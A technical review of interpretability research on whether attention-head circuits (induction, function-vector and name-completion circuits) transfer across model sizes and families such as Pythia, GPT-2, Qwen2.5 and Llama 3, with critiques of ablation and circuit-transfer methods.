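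At first, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, though less than removing function-vector heads. Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores: seven of the models had none, and the rest had an overlap of 5–15%. But the two groups were still hard to separate, because function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. So some of the damage from removing "induction heads" might have come from heads that also carried task information.

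Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In Pythia-70M, removing either kind of head had a similar effect, and the gap widened as models grew.

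The comparison at the smallest size is crude because 2% of Pythia-70M's 48 heads is a single head. The trend across the larger models is better evidence that a finding about which heads drive few-shot learning doesn't transfer across scale. The cause is unclear, because function-vector scores did not rise steadily with size. They were highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, whose heads use unusually long vectors for models of that size, and low in Pythia-70M and Llama 2.

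Removing heads as a group can also hide effects that cancel out. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on tasks where the model must infer a rule for labelling pairs of numbers. Some of the task-sensitive heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. On one task, removing the supporting heads from Pythia-410M lowered the correct label's advantage by 0.25 nats, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. Yin and Steinhardt's ranking favours heads that support the right answer, which should limit the problem but may not eliminate it, since Wang found that a group of heads that suppressed correct answers on one task supported them on another.

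### Why the two measures disagree

When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations using the in-context learning score, the ranking reversed. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Below 160 million parameters, removing either kind lowered the score no more than removing random heads did. This is hard to reconcile with the causal evidence from Olsson and colleagues' small models. The Pythia models had trained on about 30 times as much text, and the ablations spared heads that scored highly on both measures, but nobody has tested whether either difference explains the conflicting results.

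Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, reproduced the split in three new models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. One was a standard transformer, one was grown during training by duplicating layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the score more.

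Their measurements at each position in the text help explain why. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing as the text went on. The score subtracts one position from another, so any damage that is equal at both cancels out.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, so its score is the difference, 0.4. Removing its function-vector heads adds 0.3 to both losses, which leaves the score at 0.4. Removing its induction heads adds only 0.05 at token 50 and 0.15 at token 500, but the score falls to 0.3. By this measure the induction heads matter more, even though removing the function-vector heads raises both losses more. Something similar happened in Kapl and colleagues' standard model, where induction heads had more effect on the score but function-vector heads remained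 more important for predicting late tokens.

Because the score is calculated by subtraction, damage to a model can even look like improvement. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads raised the score in their small attention-only models. They attributed this to the damaged model being unable to predict some tokens in the ordinary way, which left more for in-context learning to contribute.

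The score also depends heavily on repetition. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, recalculated it using only texts in which copying an earlier sequence could not predict the 50th or the 500th token, and the sudden jump during training disappeared. Few-shot tests often require an answer that is absent from the prompt, so a head that only copies can strongly affect the standard score while contributing very little to performance on these tests.

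Model design also affects how much a model relies on induction heads. Kapl and colleagues found that the grown and looped models relied on them more than the standard model did, for both few-shot tasks and late-token predictions. A production model could therefore rely on induction heads more or less than a research model does for reasons other than size.

### Whether function-vector heads start as induction heads

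Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

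Yin and Steinhardt offered two conjectures. Induction may help a head learn a more useful function, after which the head abandons induction. Alternatively, these heads may perform induction along with something else, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. They considered the second conjecture less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot. The first conjecture doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

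Şahin and colleagues tested the role of induction by discouraging it during training. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one, they excluded from the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens, which removed 31.7% of the training signal. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, reached 93.5%, so the reduced training signal did not cause the drop in accuracy.

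The altered model still learned few-shot tasks whose answers it had to generate. It averaged 19.5% accuracy across 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some of the normal model's success came from copying answers that appeared among the examples. When the team removed examples that shared the correct answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. The altered model also developed function-vector heads, and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

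These results count against the idea that a model must go through an abrupt induction phase before it can learn few-shot tasks. They don't rule out a weaker version of the stepping-stone conjecture, because prefix matching never disappeared completely. One head in the altered model had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model, and weaker prefix-matching heads remained.

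### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues' examples suggested that a single head might handle both exact copying and translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that the two abilities depend largely on different heads in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For example, Llama 2 splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When it is about to repeat the word, its token-level induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while its concept-level induction heads attend to "ane", where the model has information about the whole word.

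To find the concept-level heads, Feucht and colleagues transferred each head's output into a prompt without the earlier word and checked whether the word's *second* token became more likely. A head that carries only the next token should have little effect on the token after that. The strongest concept-level heads overlapped little with the strongest token-level heads.

Without its token-level heads, Llama 2 could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. Removing concept-level heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at exact copying. With 32 token-level heads removed, the model tended to paraphrase sentences instead of repeating them word for word. In a similar test, Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

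Concept-level heads also differ from function-vector heads, although in each of the two Llama models one head ranked first in both groups. Feucht and colleagues transferred head outputs between translation prompts that differed in word and language. Transferring the concept-level heads' outputs changed which word Llama 2 translated, while transferring the function-vector heads' outputs changed the language of its answer instead.

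Other heads apply induction to more abstract patterns. After "cat dog cat" and "pen cup pen", the prompt "sun hat" should continue with "sun". An ordinary induction head would look for an earlier "hat", but there is none. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a mechanism in which earlier heads represent words by their roles in the pattern (ABA) and "symbolic induction heads" predict the next role. The symbolic induction heads are distinct from standard ones. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that a model trained for research also developed the first part of this mechanism, with three heads in its first layer that convert words into roles.

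Feucht and colleagues' four models were all about the same size, so it is not yet clear how the division between token-level and concept-level heads depends on size. Removing token-level heads gave the least clear results in Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. Less training could be the reason, but the models also differ in design and data. When researchers move from a small model to a large one, a test with repeated random tokens finds the heads that copy exactly but can miss the ones that the larger model needs for translation.

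## The name-completion circuit across the Pythia models

An induction head is only one part of a circuit. A whole circuit transfers across model sizes only if several kinds of head keep their functions and their connections to one another. The best-studied test case is a circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. Researchers first described it in GPT-2 small and later looked for it in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

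### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Many later studies use this logit difference as the task score.

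A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that together do roughly this in three steps.

The circuit first detects that "John" is a repeat. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first one. Induction heads, with the usual help from previous-token heads, attend instead to "went", the word after the first "John". Their output here serves mainly to mark "John" as a repeat and indicate where the name first appeared, rather than to make "went" more likely.

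In the second step, inhibition heads at the final token, "to", attend to the second "John" and copy this information to the final position. The information changes the queries of the heads in the third step, so that they attend less to "John".

In the third step, name-mover heads at "to" attend to the names in the sentence and copy them. Because of the inhibition heads, the name-mover heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average, and its logit rises the most.

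To establish these connections, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only along the route to a chosen target. The replacement is the head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They started from the heads that affect the logits directly and worked backwards. For example, they replaced each earlier head's contribution to the name movers' queries. If the logit difference fell, that head was helping the name movers find the right name.

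The circuit also includes negative name-mover heads, which attend to the right name but make it less likely, perhaps to limit the penalty when the model is wrong. Researchers now describe this as copy suppression, in which a head lowers the probability of an earlier token that the model is already predicting strongly. Backup name-mover heads copy the right name only when the regular name movers are missing, so removing the regular ones does less damage than their importance would suggest.

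The account also leaves out most of what the MLP blocks do. Removing any single block after the first had little effect, but removing all of them together left GPT-2 small unable to do the task.

### Four tasks in models of different sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, provide the main evidence that circuits of this kind transfer. They studied Pythia models throughout their training on 300 billion tokens, using name completion and three other tasks:

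- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
- choosing the pronoun that fits a name mentioned earlier
- making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are"

The researchers measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but extracted circuits only from those with up to 2.8 billion because larger models required too much compute. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the full model's performance using at most 5% of its edges.

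All but the smallest model usually reached about the same final performance on the tasks. Learning speed did not keep increasing with model size. On name completion, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models had learning curves more like Pythia-160M's.

The heads also appeared at similar times across models. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, consistent with earlier results, and name-mover heads after 2 to 8 billion. Copy-suppression heads formed over about the same period, but at different speeds and with different strengths. Formation times could therefore differ about fourfold between models, which is a small difference compared with the 300 billion tokens of the full run.

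Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills that are useful most often. Since all the Pythia models were trained on the same text, they would learn the same skills at about the same time. If so, the token counts depend on the training data, and a model trained on different text could form the same heads earlier or later.

Individual heads gained and lost functions while performance stayed stable. In Pythia-160M, layer 4, head 6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series ("12" after "11") and help with the task about years, changed too. The main one, layer 5, head 9, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as layer 11, head 0 became better at it. Tigges and colleagues think it plausible that models compensate for such losses the way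 backup name movers do, but did not test this.

Larger models tended to use larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of nodes in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both name completion and verb agreement, and 0.9 for years. With at most six model sizes, the lower correlations could easily be due to chance. Tigges and colleagues attribute the growth to more heads sharing the same role, rather than heads becoming more specialised.

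### Whether the algorithm stays the same

Since the heads change, Tigges and colleagues needed another way to tell whether the algorithm does. They worked out the name-completion circuit in the finished Pythia-160M and defined a score for each of its three steps:

score = (total effect of heads of the expected types) / (total effect of all heads that could affect that step).

The scores use the absolute value of each effect, whether it raises or lowers the logit difference. If the direct effects of all heads on the logits added up to 4.0, and the name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for 3.0 of that, the score for the last step would be 75%. The second score covers the inhibition heads' effect on the name movers, and the third covers the effect of induction and duplicate-token heads on the inhibition heads.

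The scores stayed roughly level after the circuit formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. Pythia-70M was not part of this test because it never learned the task. The main difference between sizes was that Pythia-160M's circuit, unlike those of the larger models, had no duplicate-token heads. Pythia-160M must therefore detect repeated names another way, most likely through its induction heads.

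These results are good evidence that the known algorithm operates at every size tested, but weaker evidence that larger models use nothing else. If a larger model relied heavily on an unfamiliar type of head, that head would add to the denominator but not the numerator, and the score would fall. But a score of 60% leaves 40% of the effect unexplained, and the score would be the same if one unknown mechanism supplied that 40% in a small model and a different one did in a large model.

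The tests for the expected head types are also lenient. One measure of a name mover is its copy score, which is how often a name would be among the head's top five predictions if the head attended only to that name. The name movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%, but Tigges and colleagues accepted any score above 10% if removing the head also hurt performance, so a head that mainly does something new could pass. For the first step, they accepted heads with above-average induction or duplicate-token scores, though they also checked the attention patterns by hand.

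The second score follows the information that reaches the name movers, but not the information that reaches the copy-suppression heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that in GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times as large as GPT-2 small, the head that lowers the repeated name's logit depends on mostly different heads than the name movers do. If a larger Pythia model used a new mechanism to select which name to suppress, all three scores could therefore stay the same. They would also miss changes inside the MLP blocks, because they compare only attention heads.

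### Using a small model's circuit to repair a larger one

Merullo and colleagues found every part of the GPT-2 small circuit in GPT-2 Medium, but one part behaved differently. The negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name. The negative name-mover head in GPT-2 Medium attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model predict the correct name. This head was the most important single head for the logit difference.

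| Part of the circuit | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia-160M | Pythia above 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, inhibition and name-mover heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate-token heads | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Name whose logit the suppressing heads lower | The right one | The repeated one | The repeated one | The repeated one |

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the better behaviour may result from scale. The Pythia results make this less likely. Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size, yet its copy-suppression heads also lower the repeated name's score.

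The stronger test was whether knowledge of the circuit could explain GPT-2 Medium's mistakes on another task. In the Colored Objects task, the model has to name the colour of one of three objects listed in the prompt, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. It always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

The circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The same heads detected the repeated word (here "pencil"), and many of the same name movers copied the answer, although it was now a colour. The main difference was in the middle step, where "content gatherer" heads directed the movers' attention towards the right colour, instead of inhibition heads directing it away from the wrong name. The inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right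 one.

This suggested a repair, so Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative name-mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. It rose to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and to 78.1% when they changed only the negative name-mover head.

The result for the inhibition heads is more informative than the one for the negative name-mover head. The negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was bound to help. The inhibition heads work mostly through the mover heads, which attended less to the wrong colours after the change, as expected from the name-completion circuit. This confirms that inhibition heads and mover heads are connected in the same way on both tasks. The intervention isn't a practical way to correct a model, because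 a researcher has to know which colours are wrong before choosing where the heads should attend.

The overlap between tasks was much lower in larger GPT-2 models. When Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effects on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, five of the ten name-completion heads in GPT-2 XL did a similar job on the colour task, even though they weren't among the ten strongest for it. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so two tasks can use different heads of the same kind. This analysis was preliminary and did not trace the earlier steps of either circuit.

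### When two tasks share a circuit

If two tasks use the same heads, they might share an algorithm, or the model might need those heads for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included name completion, addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit was the set of components they selected for at least half of its prompts.

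They then measured how specific each circuit was to its task:

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task without its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on it without another task's circuit).

Removing the circuit for an unrelated task reduced name-completion accuracy nearly as much as removing the name-completion circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of scoring components and 5.4 with another.

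The circuits were less alike when Li and Subramani built them from individual neurons in the MLP blocks. The gap rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points for the two methods. But the selected neurons now varied widely between prompts, and the task's circuit typically contained only about 4% of those selected for any one prompt. For name completion, removing the neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy.

Li and Subramani present their results as a challenge to how Merullo and colleagues interpreted shared heads, but the challenge only partly succeeds because the two studies looked at different components. Most of the overlap Li and Subramani found came from MLP blocks, which made up 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Merullo and colleagues compared attention heads and had some evidence that circuits don't automatically overlap. In GPT-2 Medium, only three of the 18 components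 in the circuit for completing years were also in the name-completion circuit. Their repair experiment also tested what the shared heads do, which counting shared components can't establish.

The results are a bigger problem for comparisons that only count components. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in larger models kept more of the same nodes from one checkpoint to the next, but some of that stability may come from MLP blocks that the model needs for any task. The results are less of a problem for their three algorithm scores, because each tests a connection between particular kinds of attention head.

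The circuit researchers find also depends on their method. Li and Subramani scored components in two ways, and the resulting circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. With one of the methods, circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Researchers comparing a small model with a large one should use the same method for both and check how much the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap.

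### When the wording changes

A circuit can also depend on how a researcher phrases the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this by finding a circuit for one version of a task and measuring its faithfulness on another. The versions of name completion included sentences with three people, passive sentences, and sentences that replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The paper counts a circuit as failing to transfer if, on the second version, it is less faithful than that version's own circuit by more than sampling error could explain.

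Across four tasks and three models, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs of versions, and only one transferred in another 86. The rate was lower for name completion, where both transferred in 3 of 21 pairs.

In GPT-2 small and two much larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found using names worked less well on letters, and the circuit found using letters worked less well on names. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit had a faithfulness of 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. On names, the letters circuit had a faithfulness of 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. The larger models had shortfalls of 0.08 to 0.27, so greater size did not clearly make the circuit more general. Each circuit still recovered more than half of the model's performance on the other version, so the two versions probably share much of their mechanism but not all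 of it.

High faithfulness does not rule out a mixture of mechanisms either. The same study found separate GPT-2 small circuits for name completion and for continuing a repeated sequence. These circuits had faithfulness of only −0.47 and 0.24 on each other's tasks, but a single circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. Meeting the 80% threshold that Tigges and colleagues used therefore doesn't establish that a model handles every prompt the same way.

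Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. The circuits in GPT-2 small depended strongly on which name came first, while those in Pythia-160M were more sensitive to small changes in wording. Because these two models are similar in size, a difference of this kind between a small model and a large one would not necessarily be due to scale.

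Franco and colleagues' circuits cover one prompt at a time and include only what determines where heads attend. Their name-completion circuits had an average of 76 nodes in Pythia-160M and 87 in Gemma-2 2B, which is more than ten times as large. Edges increased more, from 147 to 215. Tigges and colleagues' finding that circuits grow with model size may therefore depend partly on how they defined a circuit. The larger model's circuits were harder to interpret, however. An automated procedure found a description that fitted better than chance for 50% of the signals between components in Pythia-160M, but for only 31% in Gemma.

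Even a single version of the task may have more than one correct circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that several small, faithful circuits with very little overlap can support the same behaviour, including name completion. A search of a larger model could miss the small model's circuit because it found an alternative first. It could also find the expected circuit while the model has other ways to produce the same answer.

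### Easy tasks and one model family

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they acknowledge that this limits their conclusions. Name completion has a short, obvious solution, and nearly all the models converge on similar performance. Harder tasks may allow more kinds of algorithm, so a larger model would have more chances to use one that the smaller model lacks.

They also studied only Pythia, so their results don't show whether the same holds for models with a different architecture or training set-up. Researchers can test this by looking for the circuit in other model families, as they have with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The limit on task difficulty is harder to overcome, because when only large models can do a task, there is no small-model circuit to compare with theirs.

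## Circuits in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models

Most of the evidence that the name-completion circuit transfers across model sizes comes from Pythia. Two studies from 2026 looked at newer model families. One compared Pythia with Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models and concluded that architecture affects circuits more than size does. The other used measurements on small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to predict which components matter in larger ones.

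### Heads that share keys and values

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion. The two families have different kinds of attention. In Pythia, each head computes its own queries, keys and values, where the values are the information that the head copies from the positions it attends to. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. If a layer has h query heads and n key-value heads, the output of query head i is

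output_i = softmax(Q_i K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g = ⌊i / r⌋ and r = h / n.

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, so r is 6. Query heads 0 to 5 use key-value head 0, and query heads 6 to 11 use key-value head 1. Sharing key-value heads saves memory because a model has to store the keys and values of every earlier token while generating text.

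Sharing values between heads also changes what an ablation does. Venkatesh ablated heads by setting their values to zero. This disables one head in Pythia, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B it disables all six heads that use those values, which are half the attention heads in the layer.

### How many heads it takes to break a circuit

Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The tasks were name completion, induction on repeated random tokens, and factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". For factual recall, one test used all the facts a given model knew, and the other used only the facts every model in its family knew.

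| Model | Induction | Name completion | Facts the model knew | Facts the family shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Over 20 | 5 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 2 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 3 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 1 | 1 or 8 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing 6 heads broke induction in Qwen2.5-7B, while Pythia-1.4B took 22, even though the Qwen model is five times as large. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads, and that large models with this design may be easier to study than researchers expect.

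However, the counts are not directly comparable, because each removal in Qwen2.5 takes out a larger part of the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only 56 key-value heads, so six removals could cover up to 11% of them. The figure is up to 4% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 6% for Pythia-1.4B and 3% for Pythia-6.9B. By this measure, the induction circuits in Qwen2.5 are not clearly more concentrated than those in Pythia. After finding the right key-value head, a researcher also still has to work out which of its six or seven query heads belong to the circuit.

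Head counts can differ a lot even between models with the same kind of attention. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) removed the heads that attended most strongly to the correct token in an induction test. Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, lost all its accuracy after 11 were removed. Pythia-1B, which has only 128, lost 94% of its accuracy after three were removed and 99% after six. The two models share a tokenizer and training data, so the larger one may lose its accuracy after fewer removals simply because it has fewer, wider heads.

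Xu's counts are much lower than Venkatesh's 22 for Pythia-1.4B, partly because the two studies measured different things. Xu measured how often the correct token was the model's top prediction, which was only about 4% of the time in the intact Pythia 1B. A moderate drop in that token's logit can therefore eliminate nearly all the accuracy, while Venkatesh's measure, the loss, changes more gradually. Xu's test is also noisy. Removing randomly chosen heads from Pythia 1B sometimes raised its accuracy, once to 36%. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repetition, depending on the model. Counts from different studies therefore can't be combined into a trend with model size.

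### The missing circuit in Pythia-160M

Other work contradicts Venkatesh's report of no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M, which would be an important difference between small and large models if correct. When Xu removed two induction heads from Pythia-160M, in layers 5 and 8, the model's accuracy fell from 4.7% to 0.05%. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in its name-completion circuit. Chen and colleagues found several even in Pythia-14M, and these kept their function when the training data changed.

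Venkatesh also measured a head in layer 8 of Pythia-160M that attends strongly to the correct token. But the model's loss was 7.7 nats worse than that of a uniform guess over its vocabulary, which means it typically gave the correct token about one two-thousandth of the probability that a uniform guess would. The model may have done badly on this test for a reason unrelated to whether it has induction heads. That leaves only two Pythia models, 1.4B and 6.9B, as evidence of how the induction count changes with size.

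### Why one head in layer 0 matters so much

Venkatesh's factual-recall test had 493 prompts with one-token answers. Removing all the attention heads in layer 0, the first layer, reduced accuracy by 36% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 93% in Qwen2.5-7B. The most important head for factual recall was in layer 4 of the smallest model and layer 0 of the other two. For name completion, it was in the last layer of the smallest model and layer 0 of the other two.

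Venkatesh describes this as a phase change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The difference is large, but the study tested no model between those sizes, so the change could be abrupt or gradual. The two models also have different numbers of layers and heads.

The paper is inconsistent about how many heads must be removed to break factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The results table gives one, while the text gives both one and eight. Eight seems more likely, because ablating layers 0 and 4 together reduced accuracy from 54% to 12.7%, a relative loss of about 77%, and it would be surprising if removing a single head did more damage. The shift to layer 0 in the larger models doesn't depend on which count is right.

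A more serious problem is that the layer-0 head may not be part of a circuit for recalling facts. In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the key-value head that mattered most for factual recall also mattered most for name completion. These tasks have little in common, so the head may do something the model needs for almost any text. Venkatesh found that removing heads from other layers did no comparable damage, but this doesn't show that the layer-0 head is specific to either task.

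Other experiments give good reason to expect general damage. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that removing the first layer was catastrophic for four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, while their middle layers were much less important. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that only the first layer was crucial. Those experiments removed the layer's MLP block along with its attention heads, but Xu saw general damage from removing attention alone. In a 51-million-parameter model, removing all 16 heads in the first layer raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96, while removing only the four heads that the model used to retrieve a code word raised it to 1.82. Venkatesh could have tested for general damage by measuring the loss on unrelated text after removing the layer-0 head.

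Even if the damage is general, Qwen2.5 seems to depend on its first attention layer in a way that the larger Pythia models don't. On the shared facts, removing all the heads in any one layer of Pythia-1.4B or Pythia-6.9B reduced accuracy by at most 30%. But on the larger set of facts that Pythia-6.9B knew, removing the heads in layer 16 alone reduced accuracy to zero. So a single layer can be a bottleneck even in a model without grouped-query attention.

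### Is it the architecture?

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention. The prompts for factual recall also differed, with Pythia completing plain sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions. To isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, someone would have to train matched models with and without it.

The choice of facts also affects the claim that Qwen2.5's circuits are more stable. Venkatesh found that the same heads dominated in Qwen2.5 whether the test used all the facts a model recalled or only those shared across its family, while in Pythia the top heads changed. But the 230 shared Qwen2.5 facts made up 70–86% of those each model recalled, so the two tests used mostly the same facts. The 84 shared Pythia facts made up 24% of those Pythia-6.9B recalled and 32% of those Pythia-1.4B recalled. Some of the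 instability in Pythia could come from this smaller overlap between the tests.

The broader idea that a model's family can matter more than its size has better support. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined the circuits that models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters use to compare numbers. These circuits were very similar across sizes within the Qwen family but qualitatively different in other families. Families differ in both design and training, so this doesn't identify attention as the cause. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports a more specific effect in 12 models. Early layers combine the pieces of a split word, and the number of layers this takes depends on how the model encodes token positions rather than on its size.

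### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues learned mappings between smaller and larger models from the same family.

They first gave each attention head and MLP block in the small model an importance score for the task, estimated from gradients. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 528 of these components and the 3-billion-parameter model has 700. A learned matrix W, with one weight for each pair of components, converts the small model's scores s into scores for the larger model:

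ŝ_j = Σ_i s_i W_ij.

The method then turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, m_j = σ(ŝ_j), using the sigmoid function σ. These numbers form a soft mask, which determines how much of each component to preserve. When the larger model runs, the output of component j becomes a blend of its outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts:

A_j = m_j A_j(clean) + (1 − m_j) A_j(corrupted).

Suppose the small model has two components, with scores of 0.8 and 0.1, and their weights for a head in the larger model are 4 and −2. The head's score is 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.0, and σ(3.0) is about 0.95, so the head keeps about 95% of its clean output. With weights of −3 and 2, the score would be −2.2 and the head would keep about 10%.

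Training adjusts W to minimise

loss = KL(P_clean ‖ P_masked) + λ × (average of m_j).

The KL term is small when the masked model assigns nearly the same probabilities as the intact one. The second term penalises preserving many components. Without it, a W that preserved the whole model would get a perfect score. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Researchers can train W without first finding a circuit in the larger model, but they must run that model many times. The method saves computation only if they reuse W for several tasks.

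### What the transfer scores mean

Shao and colleagues evaluated predicted circuits with a score from *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). They ranked the components, kept only the top fraction k, and measured faithfulness at ten values of k, from 0.1% to 100%. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A ranking that recovered the model's full performance with very few components would score about 1.

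The two largest values of k are 50% and 100%. If a ranking recovers nothing with half the components kept, faithfulness is 0 at k = 50% and 1 at k = 100%, where nothing has been removed. The area under the curve between those points is ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. A useless ranking therefore scores 0.25, as untrained random maps did.

For the transfer from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters in Llama 3, the main results were:

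| Task | Random map | Direct attribution | Zero-shot transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Easier science questions | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Harder science questions | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Direct attribution scores the larger model's own components with gradients. Zero-shot transfer trains W on the other five tasks and then applies it to the one being tested. Zero-shot transfer did better on average, which is surprising because direct attribution uses the larger model's behaviour on the tested task itself.

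But direct attribution barely beat the random map on name completion and addition, and only matched it on subtraction. Zero-shot transfer did better overall only because of the arithmetic tasks. On the other four tasks, direct attribution averaged 0.44 and zero-shot transfer 0.41.

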